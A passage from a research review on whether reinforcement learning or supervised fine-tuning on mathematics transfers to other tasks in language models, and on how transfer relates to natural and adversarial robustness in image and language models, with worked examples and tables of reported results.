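| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | RL | 24.7 | 24.7 | +76.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 54.8 | 40.4 | −6.8 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | 60.3 | 57.0 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 21.1 | 20.6 | −3.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 56.8 | 25.5 | −34.6 |

The smallest RL model has the highest index but no overall gain. Its score on questions about a passage rose from 0.3 to 1.3, which counts as a gain of 333% and outweighs small losses on following instructions and common sense. The RL model DAPO-Qwen-32B lost about 14 points and the SFT model LIMO-32B about 3, yet their indexes are almost the same because DAPO-Qwen-32B's very large gain in mathematics shrank its index.

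The RL and SFT models also had different starting points. Every RL model in the audit began as a base model, while seven of the nine SFT models began as instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions and so had more of that ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on following instructions. SimpleRL-7B, an RL model of the same size, rose from 47.4 to 48.4, so the two models ended up about equally good at following instructions.

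The audit includes one fairer comparison, between two models that both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on a dataset that covers subjects such as chemistry and business as well as mathematics. Other developers trained the first, General-Reasoner, with RL, and Huan and colleagues trained the second with SFT. The non-reasoning average went from 45.7 to 23.3 with SFT and to 45.9 with RL. The paper prints an index of +38.9 for the RL model, but calculating it from the printed scores gives about −6.5. The comparison supports the claim that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but not the claim that RL improves performance on non-reasoning tasks.

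### Forgetting or unusable answers

Some of the SFT models' scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up claims, requires yes-or-no answers. Random guessing would score about 50% if the answers were balanced, but the SFT model trained on long reasoning scored 2.3%. It probably failed to give a clear yes or no on most questions.

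Results for the finished version of Qwen3-14B point the same way. Users can switch this model's thinking mode on or off without changing its weights. Huan and colleagues tested both modes:

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| Common sense about time | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| Following instructions | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 5.5 | 70.7 |

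An SFT model that has learned to imitate long reasoning may score badly because training has switched on that mode, which cannot erase the model's knowledge. In one example from the paper, a prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request first. The SFT model instead starts by discussing what it needs to do, then repeats itself for more than 3,000 tokens. The RL model repeats the request and writes the email.

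This can't explain everything, since the copy trained on direct answers also scored only 3.3% on HaluEval. For a user, getting no answer is as bad as getting a wrong one, but the two problems may need different fixes. A change of mode or a little training on short answers might get the model to answer, while recovering lost knowledge would presumably take more.

### The same training on Qwen and Gemma

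Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same maths problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved overall at mathematics after RL, although Gemma improved much less. On the 14 other tests, they moved in opposite directions on eight. These are five of the clearest cases:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Gemma before | Gemma after RL |
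|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |

The training data and the method aren't enough to predict which tasks will benefit. It isn't clear why the results differed between Gemma and Qwen, because the models come from different families and only Gemma had already learned to follow instructions. Comparing base and instruct versions of the same model would help separate these explanations.

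Even Qwen's results differ from those in the earlier study. After RL, its instruction-following score rose from 69.2 to 70.0 in Huan and colleagues' experiment but fell from 66.2 to 59.6 in Cheng and colleagues'. Its HaluEval score rose by 5 points in the first experiment and fell by almost 7 in the second. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps rather than 140 and tested the model somewhat differently. Such small differences can evidently determine whether a modest change counts as transfer or forgetting.

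One of the losses again involved how the model presented its answer. When asked to look up facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made one correct request to a software tool and stopped. After RL, the model made the same request but then simulated further interaction and repeated the request, so the test marked it wrong.

SFT did much more damage than RL. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14. Both had imitated the same solutions from Qwen3-32B, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that these were closer to how the smaller Qwen model already solved problems than to how Gemma did. Qwen still scored higher after SFT than after RL on some tests, with 56.1 against 47.3 in science and 63.0 against 33.1 on a 2024 maths competition.

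The researchers tested the SFT models with thinking switched on, so some of these losses may again come from unusable answers. Two of the 14 tests avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Qwen improved after SFT on both of these tests, which cover medical questions and common sense about time. Gemma lost 5 points on one and 9 on the other, far less than on HaluEval, where it fell from 61.2 to 0.

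### How RL could favour some strategies over others

Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why the same training can help one task and harm another. In their model, a language model first picks a strategy, such as searching through every case or simplifying an equation, and then carries it out. RL on mathematics changes how likely the language model is to pick each strategy, and these changes carry over to other tasks.

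Suppose that on a new task the model would pick one of three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that training favours the first two. After long training, the third strategy disappears. The first two keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities become 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, its chance of success changes like this:

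| Strategies that work on the new task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Only the second | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Only the third | 0.2 | 0 |
| The second and third | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The general formula is

success after RL = P(strategy is favoured and works) ÷ P(strategy is favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the original model. Transfer is positive when working strategies make up a larger share of the favoured strategies than of all strategies.

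The strategies that training favours depend on the training problems and how closely each one resembles the new task. Suppose two training problems have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the new task. A strategy that works on both has a support of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and one that works only on the first has a support of 0.8. Training keeps the strategies with the highest support, so it keeps the first two strategies, which work on both problems, and drops the third, which works only on the first.

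SFT reinforces a strategy only on the problems where the teacher used it. If the teacher always used the first strategy, the second would disappear too, even though it also works on every training problem. The success rate on a new task that needs the second strategy would then be 0 after SFT, compared with 0.375 after RL. But if the teacher had always used the second strategy, SFT would raise that success rate to 1. On this account, the result of SFT is less predictable than that of RL because it depends heavily on the teacher.

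The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats the internal features representing each problem as fixed, although real training changes them. The success formula also assumes that RL doesn't change how well the model carries out strategies on the new task. The result describes the end of very long training, when a strategy with slightly less support than the leaders vanishes. Nobody can list a real model's strategies and measure their support in advance, so the theorem explains how mixed results could arise, but we can't yet use it to predict them.

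The researchers did find some evidence for a shift in strategies. They collected 16 solutions from Qwen before and after RL for each of 240 questions, then used another language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used the same one every time.

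However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 solutions to that question. This doesn't show that RL invented new strategies, because the original model may also use them, but rarely. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that the strategy won't appear in 16 attempts.

With many more attempts, the results were mixed. On the 2024 maths competition, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On the 2025 competition, that number rose from 23 to 25. On BoxNet, a logic task that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. The competition counts each changed by only two problems, so they are weak evidence that RL either narrows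 or widens what a model can do.

### Which subjects gain from training on others

Studies that train only on mathematics can't show whether it transfers differently from other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using the GURU dataset. They used reinforcement learning to train base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time, then tested each trained model on all six.

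Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (working out what code does without running it) only after training on the same subject. The GURU researchers think this is because pre-training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. In their view, RL on almost any subject can bring out existing abilities, while less familiar subjects require the model to learn something new. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pre-training data.

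The apparent similarity of two subjects was a poor predictor of transfer between them. Simulation and programming both involve reading code, yet training on programming did little to improve performance on simulation. Within a subject, training on other subjects improved scores more on easier tests than on harder ones. The researchers picked the version of each model that scored best on average across the test tasks, so the reported transfer may be slightly overstated.

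Training on harder maths problems lowered scores on some other tasks. In a separate comparison, the GURU researchers trained one model on a broad mix of maths problems and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on a difficult maths competition (21.7 against 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test (73.1 against 82.3). On a harder programming test, the two models differed by only 0.4 points. A developer who compared the models only on maths would have missed the drop on HumanEval.

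The most direct remedy is to train on several subjects. A model trained on all six did about as well on each subject as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. It saw 18,000 examples rather than 3,000, so its training was both longer and more varied, but the subjects didn't seem to interfere with each other much. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's maths data. Its score on programming contests rose from 23.6 after mathematics alone to 30.2, and its score on the 2024 maths competition rose from 33.1 to 46.2. It was still worse than the original model at using tools and following instructions.

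Training on mathematics may also make later training more effective. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave two smaller models a short round of SFT on mathematics, then RL on mathematics, then RL on six subjects together. The maths RL reduced scores in programming and simulation, and logic scores stayed near zero. But after the final stage, the Qwen model scored 61.3, compared with 57.7 when the maths RL was skipped, and the Llama model scored 51.5, compared with 47.0.

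A test straight after the maths stage would therefore have shown negative transfer to programming, even though the stage was part of the better training sequence. Such a test measures forward transfer, the effect before any training on the new task, which can differ from the benefit that remains after that training. The maths stage also added training time, so Pang and colleagues' result doesn't prove that mathematics was the best use of it.

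### How far "RL transfers, SFT forgets" holds

Averaging Cheng, Huang and colleagues' 14 tests outside mathematics separates the two halves of the claim. The lower rows leave out CoQA, the test with questions about a passage:

| Average score | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all 14 tests | 38.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma, all 14 tests | 46.8 | 47.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen, without CoQA | 40.2 | 40.7 | 23.8 |
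| Gemma, without CoQA | 46.3 | 45.3 | 22.2 |

RL caused far less damage than SFT in both models, as it did in both like-for-like comparisons in Huan and colleagues' study. This is the best-supported part of the claim. But the evidence comes from SFT on another model's solutions at a high learning rate, and some of the damage is probably bad formatting. It doesn't show that SFT must cause forgetting, and LIMO-32B lost very little.

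The evidence that RL on mathematics improves other tasks is weaker. CoQA compares a model's answer with a short reference answer, so a model can gain many points by learning to stop sooner. Without CoQA, the average score after RL rose half a point for Qwen and fell about one point for Gemma. These averages combine real gains, in planning and science for Qwen and in tool use for Gemma, with real losses. Both models also did somewhat worse on two tests that include refusing harmful requests, with Qwen falling from 74.0 to 66.3 on one.

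All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used a version of Qwen. The results may not apply directly to larger commercial models, which train on many subjects at once. If a developer has to train on mathematics alone, RL looks like the safer choice, but it still makes sense to test the model on every task that matters. Training on a particular task is much more likely to improve performance on it than training on mathematics.

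## Whether models that transfer well are also robust

If a network fine-tunes well on a hospital's eye scans, the hospital will also want it to keep working when a clinic buys a new camera. Networks that transfer well tend to be more robust, but this could be because larger networks trained on more data usually do better on almost every test. In the same way, taller schoolchildren know more words because they are older. To find a more direct link, researchers have to account for differences in the models' overall performance.

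### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy on shifted data. They found a strong, nearly linear correlation for variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and for satellite images and wildlife photographs. It held across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation was stronger than domain adaptation theory suggests, but it was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of tissue images called Camelyon17.

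The line gives an expected score for each model:

expected out-of-distribution accuracy = a × in-distribution accuracy + b

Suppose networks that get 70% on photographs get 45% on drawings, and networks that get 80% on photographs get 60% on drawings. Then a = 1.5 and b = −60. A new network that gets 76% on photographs should get 54% on drawings. If it actually gets 59%, its effective robustness is +5 points. Another network gets 84% on photographs and 66% on drawings, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero, but it is still the better choice for drawings. Effective robustness is useful for research because it shows whether a model's performance on drawings depends on something besides ordinary accuracy, but it isn't a reason to choose the model.

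Drawing the line requires labelled data from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a similar pattern in how often two networks agree, which can be measured without labels. Where that pattern holds, a hospital could use unlabelled scans from a new clinic to estimate how accurate its networks will be there.

Models' accuracies on familiar and new data can also be correlated by accident. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict whether American adults earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on people from other states. Some models used a table of facts about each person, and others used a language model's numerical summary of those facts. Many of the models that used summaries collapsed, giving the same answer for everybody. If 65% of people in one state and 85% in another earn less than $50,000, a model that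 always predicts the lower income scores 65% and 85%, whatever its training data. The paper found that collapse could inflate the correlation between the two accuracies, so it's worth checking whether a model gives everybody the same answer before trusting the correlation.

### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

The line can also slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when a network memorises wrong labels and its inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task.

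A network can learn an image's wrong label only by using something that sets the image apart, such as a patch of background. Relying on these details does little harm on new images from the same source, but if the background changes in all the images, many small errors can add up.

The researchers tested this on satellite images whose labels they had artificially linked to geographic region, so networks could use the region as a shortcut to predict the label. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, with and without label noise, and evaluated them on images without the artificial link.

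| Training labels | Did the network fit all of them? | Link between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The shortcut wasn't enough to reverse the relationship, and neither was label noise if training stopped before the network had memorised the noise. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relationship stayed positive at low noise levels and became negative at higher ones.

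Sanyal and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear models. Suppose a model gives an image a score of 2, and any score above 0 means the correct class. The model also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 50 irrelevant features. A shift moves each of these features by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The average score is now −0.5, which is wrong. With 100 irrelevant features, the score falls by 5, to −3. The theorem puts the chance of an error at no less than

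1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = (average fall in score − original score)² ÷ (2 × k × σ² × M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features, M is the largest weight on any of them, and σ measures how much the shift varies from image to image. With σ = 1, the chance of an error is at least 22% for 50 irrelevant features and at least 98.9% for 100.

More training data may not make a model more robust. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set of 1,000 images contains 50 errors for the model to memorise, and one of 100,000 contains 5,000. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered it out of distribution.

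The satellite experiment corrupted each label with probability 0.5, which is a very high noise level, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. Engineers with noisy labels still have a good reason to stop training before the model fits every training label.

### The comparison of 39 image models

Djolonga and colleagues compared robustness and transfer across 39 image classifiers from 12 families, in what they believe was the first systematic study of the two together. Some models were trained only on ImageNet, and others also on larger labelled collections, unlabelled images or video. The largest had 900 million parameters. All ended up as ImageNet classifiers, so the same robustness tests could be run on each without further training.

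The researchers calculated 23 robustness scores from tests on newly collected photographs, objects in unusual poses, images with added blur or noise, and video frames. One video score counts an answer as correct only if the classifier is also right about the ten frames before and the ten after. To measure transfer, they fine-tuned each model on Zhai and colleagues' 19 tasks and averaged its accuracies.

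Djolonga and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between models' average robustness and average transfer, but ImageNet accuracy correlated with transfer at least as strongly. When they subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its robustness score, the correlation with transfer fell to 0.12.

Four made-up models show how this can happen:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Robustness | Transfer | Robustness minus ImageNet accuracy |
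|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| B | 70 | 51 | 65 | −19 |
| C | 80 | 61 | 70 | −19 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 75 | −20 |

Robustness and transfer rise together, with a correlation above 0.99. But the last column has a correlation of exactly zero with transfer, so once we know a model's ImageNet accuracy, knowing its robustness doesn't further help predict how well it transfers.

The link to accuracy doesn't have to be this strong. If accuracy correlates at 0.9 with robustness and at 0.8 with transfer, and nothing else connects robustness and transfer, then their correlation will be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is close to the observed 0.73, although the 0.9 and 0.8 are invented.

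The 0.12 only approximates the correlation between transfer and effective robustness, because subtracting ImageNet accuracy doesn't completely remove its influence unless robustness rises by one point for every point of accuracy. On the line for photographs and drawings, a network with 70% on photographs has a difference of 45 − 70 = −25, and one with 80% has 60 − 80 = −20. The second looks five points more robust, even though both are on the line. If the line were less steep than one for one, subtraction would make the more accurate network look less robust. Measuring each network's distance from a fitted line would have removed the effect of accuracy better, and might have given a somewhat different number.

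### What 39 models can and can't show

With only 39 models, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.42 by the usual formula, which assumes that the models are independent. They aren't, because at least 13 of them are versions of a single design, Big Transfer, in different sizes and with different training data. If each of the 12 families counted as one independent observation, the range would be about −0.5 to 0.65. So the data can't rule out a moderate link between transfer and robustness beyond what accuracy explains, but they do show that the correlation of 0.73 is weak evidence for one.

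The results behind the average also differ by type of task. Djolonga and colleagues split the 19 tasks into everyday photographs, specialised images (medical and satellite), and "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distances. No robustness score predicted transfer well for the specialised or structured tasks, and plain ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for the structured ones. A good robustness score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transfer to a hospital's eye scans.

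Some families of models transferred less well than their ImageNet and robustness scores would suggest. One possible reason is their normalisation method, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range. Networks that use batch normalisation, a very common method, transfer less well than those that use group normalisation with standardised weights. Engineers could therefore choose a network with good robustness scores and still get poor transfer because of a design detail that those scores don't reflect.

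The transfer score here is absolute transfer performance, so it may partly reflect a model's architecture rather than its pre-training. The researchers also didn't test the robustness of the fine-tuned networks. The 0.73 relates a network's robustness as an ImageNet classifier to its accuracy on new tasks, but the hospital needs to know whether the network will still be robust after it is fine-tuned to classify eye diseases.

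### Robustness after fine-tuning

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) came closer to the hospital's question in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They started with nine architectures pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on other image datasets. They tested each network on fresh data like its fine-tuning data and on related datasets with the same labels, such as sketches after fine-tuning on photographs. This gave 172 pairs of datasets, with four typical patterns:

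- On some pairs, the two accuracies followed a rising line.
- On others, networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different out-of-distribution accuracy.
- On some pairs, every network did badly out of distribution, however well it did in distribution.
- On the rest, there was no clear relationship.

In Wenzel and colleagues' data, accuracy on ImageNet was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, but this relationship was not typical across their wider range of tasks. ImageNet results may therefore have made it look more universal than it is.

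Wenzel and colleagues never saw out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. Sanyal and colleagues produced such a fall by combining a shortcut with heavy label noise and full memorisation, and Kumar and colleagues' work on distorted features shows that changing the fine-tuning method can raise one accuracy and lower the other. Wenzel and colleagues accept that such trade-offs may exist but suspect that they are uncommon in test sets not designed to produce them. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy among the measures that need only in-distribution data, so raising it seems like a sensible default, even if the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

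The researchers also asked whether robustness before fine-tuning carries over to the new task. They fitted a line for each pair of datasets and checked what could explain the remaining differences. Plain ImageNet accuracy was among the most useful measures, so a better starting network seems to provide a little extra robustness on the new task. Robustness to shifted versions of ImageNet explained little more. This agrees with Djolonga and colleagues' result, but this study used far more networks and measured robustness on the new task.

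Robustness also differed somewhat between architectures. A vision transformer and a ResNet-50 had the same average in-distribution error, 12.4%, but their average out-of-distribution errors were 38.4% and 40.6%. The architecture might not be the cause, because the two networks had different pre-training and the transformer had been trained on more data.

Accuracy on a different shifted dataset was the best predictor, and it added considerable predictive power beyond in-distribution accuracy. A hospital that plans to supply its network to ten clinics could first test it on labelled scans from one or two of them. The result would only be a prediction, because networks that perform equally well at one strength of shift can differ widely at a slightly greater one.

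### Adversarial robustness can improve transfer

Robustness to a new camera is different from robustness to someone trying to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to change the model's answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), notes that such changes exist for virtually any image and network, even though most networks cope well with random noise.

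A linear model shows how both can be true. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the model puts a weight of 0.01 on each. The image's score is 0.5, and the answer changes if the score falls below 0. An attacker can lower every pixel by 0.005, which lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.005 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.005.

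Adversarial training reduces this weakness. At each step, it searches for the change to each training image that increases the error most, up to a maximum size ε, and trains the network on the altered images. A larger ε makes the network more robust to attack but usually less accurate on ordinary images. Since models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to transfer better, we might expect adversarial training to make transfer worse.

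It didn't for Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who tested the idea in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They pre-trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet and transferred them to 12 image tasks, including aircraft, birds, food and textures. These are the averages of the 12 accuracies they report:

| Training on the target task | Standard network | Robust network |
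|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| Whole network | 86.6% | 87.3% |

When only the output layer was trained, the robust network did better on all 12 tasks, though on a few the difference was tiny. When the whole network was fine-tuned, it did better on nine, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. Much of the gain came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small images. Without them, the average gain falls from 5.2 to 2.7 points for the output layer and from 0.8 to 0.5 points for the whole network, so robustness helps only slightly when the whole network can be fine-tuned. Robust networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in images.

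Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness have separate effects on transfer. At a given level of robustness, a more accurate network transfers better, and at a given level of accuracy, a more robust one does. The two effects pull against each other because adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy. Their results for three architectures, with CIFAR-10 as the target, illustrate the argument:

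| Architecture | Standard: ImageNet | Standard: CIFAR-10 | Robust: ImageNet | Robust: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73.7% | 96.1% | 56.8% | 97.3% |
| D | 65.3% | 95.9% | 50.1% | 96.9% |
| F | 61.0% | 95.6% | 41.0% | 96.0% |

Among models trained the same way, architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on CIFAR-10. But for every architecture, the robust version does better on CIFAR-10 than the standard one, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 15 to 20 points lower, so ImageNet accuracy can't be the only thing that affects transfer.

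It isn't clear why robustness helps transfer. One hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, so its features become more like those people use. Just making a network ignore more things isn't enough, since the robust networks transferred better than networks trained to ignore texture.

The best ε varied widely between tasks. It was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for the others. Salman and colleagues think fine detail matters here. In an extreme case, the correct label might depend on a single pixel, and a network trained to ignore changes of that size couldn't distinguish the classes. When the researchers shrank all the images to the size of CIFAR-10's and enlarged them again, the other tasks responded to ε much as CIFAR-10 did. The early signs of some eye diseases are tiny, so a hospital screening for them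 would probably need a small ε and would have to try several values.

This is evidence that one kind of robustness, resistance to attack, helps transfer. The same networks may still lose accuracy on images from a new camera. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts almost as well alone as it did combined with resistance to attack.

### When resistance to attack survives transfer

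Salman and colleagues measured how accurate their networks were on the new tasks, but not how well they resisted attack there. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022), by Nern, Georgi and colleagues, studies resistance to attack on new tasks under linear probing, which means freezing the pre-trained features and training only a new output layer.

Their measure, the adversarial sensitivity score, is the furthest that an attacker can move an image's features with a change of the allowed size, averaged over a set of images. Engineers can calculate it from unlabelled images before training anything on the new task. Nern and colleagues prove that an attacker can't change the answer for an image if the features move by no more than

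(score of the chosen class − score of a rival class) ÷ (distance between the two classes' weights)

for every rival class. For example, if the chosen class leads its only rival by 3 and the distance between their weights is 2, the features can move by up to 1.5. If the attacker can move them by at most 1, the answer is safe. A robust output layer therefore needs features that barely move, or classes that are far apart.

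The guarantee is conservative. In one test, 85.3% of a network's answers were correct and withstood the attack, but the formula could certify only 56.2%, all of which withstood it.

Nern and colleagues took two networks that had gone through adversarial training, one on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, and transferred each to three tasks. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary images, followed by accuracy under attack:

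| Pre-trained on | New task | Sensitivity on the new task | Output layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 2.11 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
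| ImageNet | Scenes | 2.75 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

The CIFAR-100 network had a sensitivity score of 1.0 on the data it was trained on, and the ImageNet network had a score of 1.27. Frozen networks mostly kept their robustness when their sensitivity on the new images stayed near these values. The ImageNet network's sensitivity rose to 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on the clothing images, and it lost most or all of its robustness. Both sets consist of tiny images that the researchers had to enlarge, so they look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

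In the table, fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the CIFAR-100 network's robustness on two of the three tasks, but it greatly improved the ImageNet network's robustness on the two tasks where the frozen features had failed. The sensitivity score didn't predict robustness after fine-tuning, presumably because fine-tuning changes the features the score describes. Training the output layer first and then the whole network gave the best results for the ImageNet network, including 73.9% under attack on the clothing images, but the same method gave the CIFAR-100 network only 1.4% under attack on CIFAR-10.

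Two pre-trained networks and three tasks are too little evidence for a general rule about fine-tuning. The guarantee for frozen features doesn't depend on the number of experiments, but it covers only attacks of the size used to calculate the sensitivity score.

### Language and vision-language models

The comparisons of transfer and robustness date from 2020 to 2022 and cover image classifiers. Models that handle text, or text and images together, have much broader training. Djolonga and colleagues measured transfer and robustness in dozens of models, then removed the effect of general ability. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does the same with these more broadly trained models, though several recent papers examine parts of the question.

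The closest study is *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters and trained on at most 128 examples. At many points during training, the researchers tested them on data like the training data and on seven other datasets for the same kind of task. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from in-distribution accuracy, then calculated how far the model was above or below it. This distance measures effective robustness, here for one model at different points in its training. They then tested whether a model above the curve on one dataset tended to be above it on the others.

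There was no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The scores of the largest model in each family, taken at the point in training where in-distribution accuracy was highest, show why one shifted test isn't enough:

| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
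|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Sentences from science questions (SciTail) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| Sentence pairs with similar wording (PAWS) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%. OPT looks more robust on the science sentences, while OLMo2 does on the pairs with similar wording. If effective robustness on one test doesn't carry over to another, averaging many tests into a single robustness score, as Djolonga and colleagues did, may not make much sense for these models.

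The two studies don't directly contradict each other. When Djolonga and colleagues used a fitted line to remove the effect of ImageNet accuracy, the remaining differences between robustness scores reflected roughly one common factor. But they compared different models, some trained on far more data than others. Boglioni and colleagues compared a single model at different points in its training, where differences are likely to be smaller and more random. They also studied only one kind of task and couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pre-training.

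*OODBench* (2026) compares how vision-language models fail on out-of-distribution images with how they fail on difficult but ordinary ones. Failure patterns on different random sets of difficult images had correlations above 0.9 with each other, but the pattern on out-of-distribution images had a correlation of −0.65 with the pattern on difficult ones. So a model's performance on difficult ordinary images may be a poor guide to its performance on out-of-distribution ones. The benchmark doesn't measure transfer, though.

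Recent work on image models also shows that the answer depends on what "robust" means. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 models could detect images from outside the categories they were trained on. More accurate models tended to be better at this (a correlation of 0.38), but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level of a standard ResNet-50. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). A hospital might care about this more than accuracy on drawings, because a network that detects an unfamiliar kind of scan can pass it to a doctor.

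Repeating the 2020 design with current models would be difficult. Measuring effective robustness requires a test on data like the training data, and it's hard to say what that is for a model trained on much of the web. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed for CLIP, sketches may seem like a shift from the training data but be quite common in it. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning each model on the same small dataset and measuring robustness to shifts from that dataset, as Wenzel and colleagues did.

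### Whether better transfer makes a system more robust

Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that improving a model's transfer makes it more robust. To test that, researchers need to change one thing about a model and measure its transfer and robustness before and after.

More pre-training seems to improve both transfer and robustness. Djolonga and colleagues pre-trained a large network on between 1 and 13 million images, for different lengths of time, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Errors on most of the shifted tests were 20% to 30% lower with the most data and training than with the least. Earlier work had found that the same kind of scaling improves transfer. Djolonga and colleagues also pasted cut-out objects onto natural backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and angle. With more pre-training data, accuracy depended less on all three. It seems plausible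 that this lower sensitivity would also help with new tasks, although Speicher and colleagues' work suggests that it could harm tasks where the model must predict position or angle.

This makes scale a shared cause of better transfer and better robustness, so a company that buys more data and computing power can expect some improvement in both. But a method that improves transfer can also make a model less robust. Fine-tuning all of Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, instead of only its output layer, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.9% to 94.2% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%.

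Robustness can also improve without any change to what a model has learned. Djolonga and colleagues found that most of their models did significantly better on photographs of objects in unusual poses when tested at a better-chosen image resolution. Changing the resolution didn't change the weights, so the same features were available for fine-tuning on a new task.

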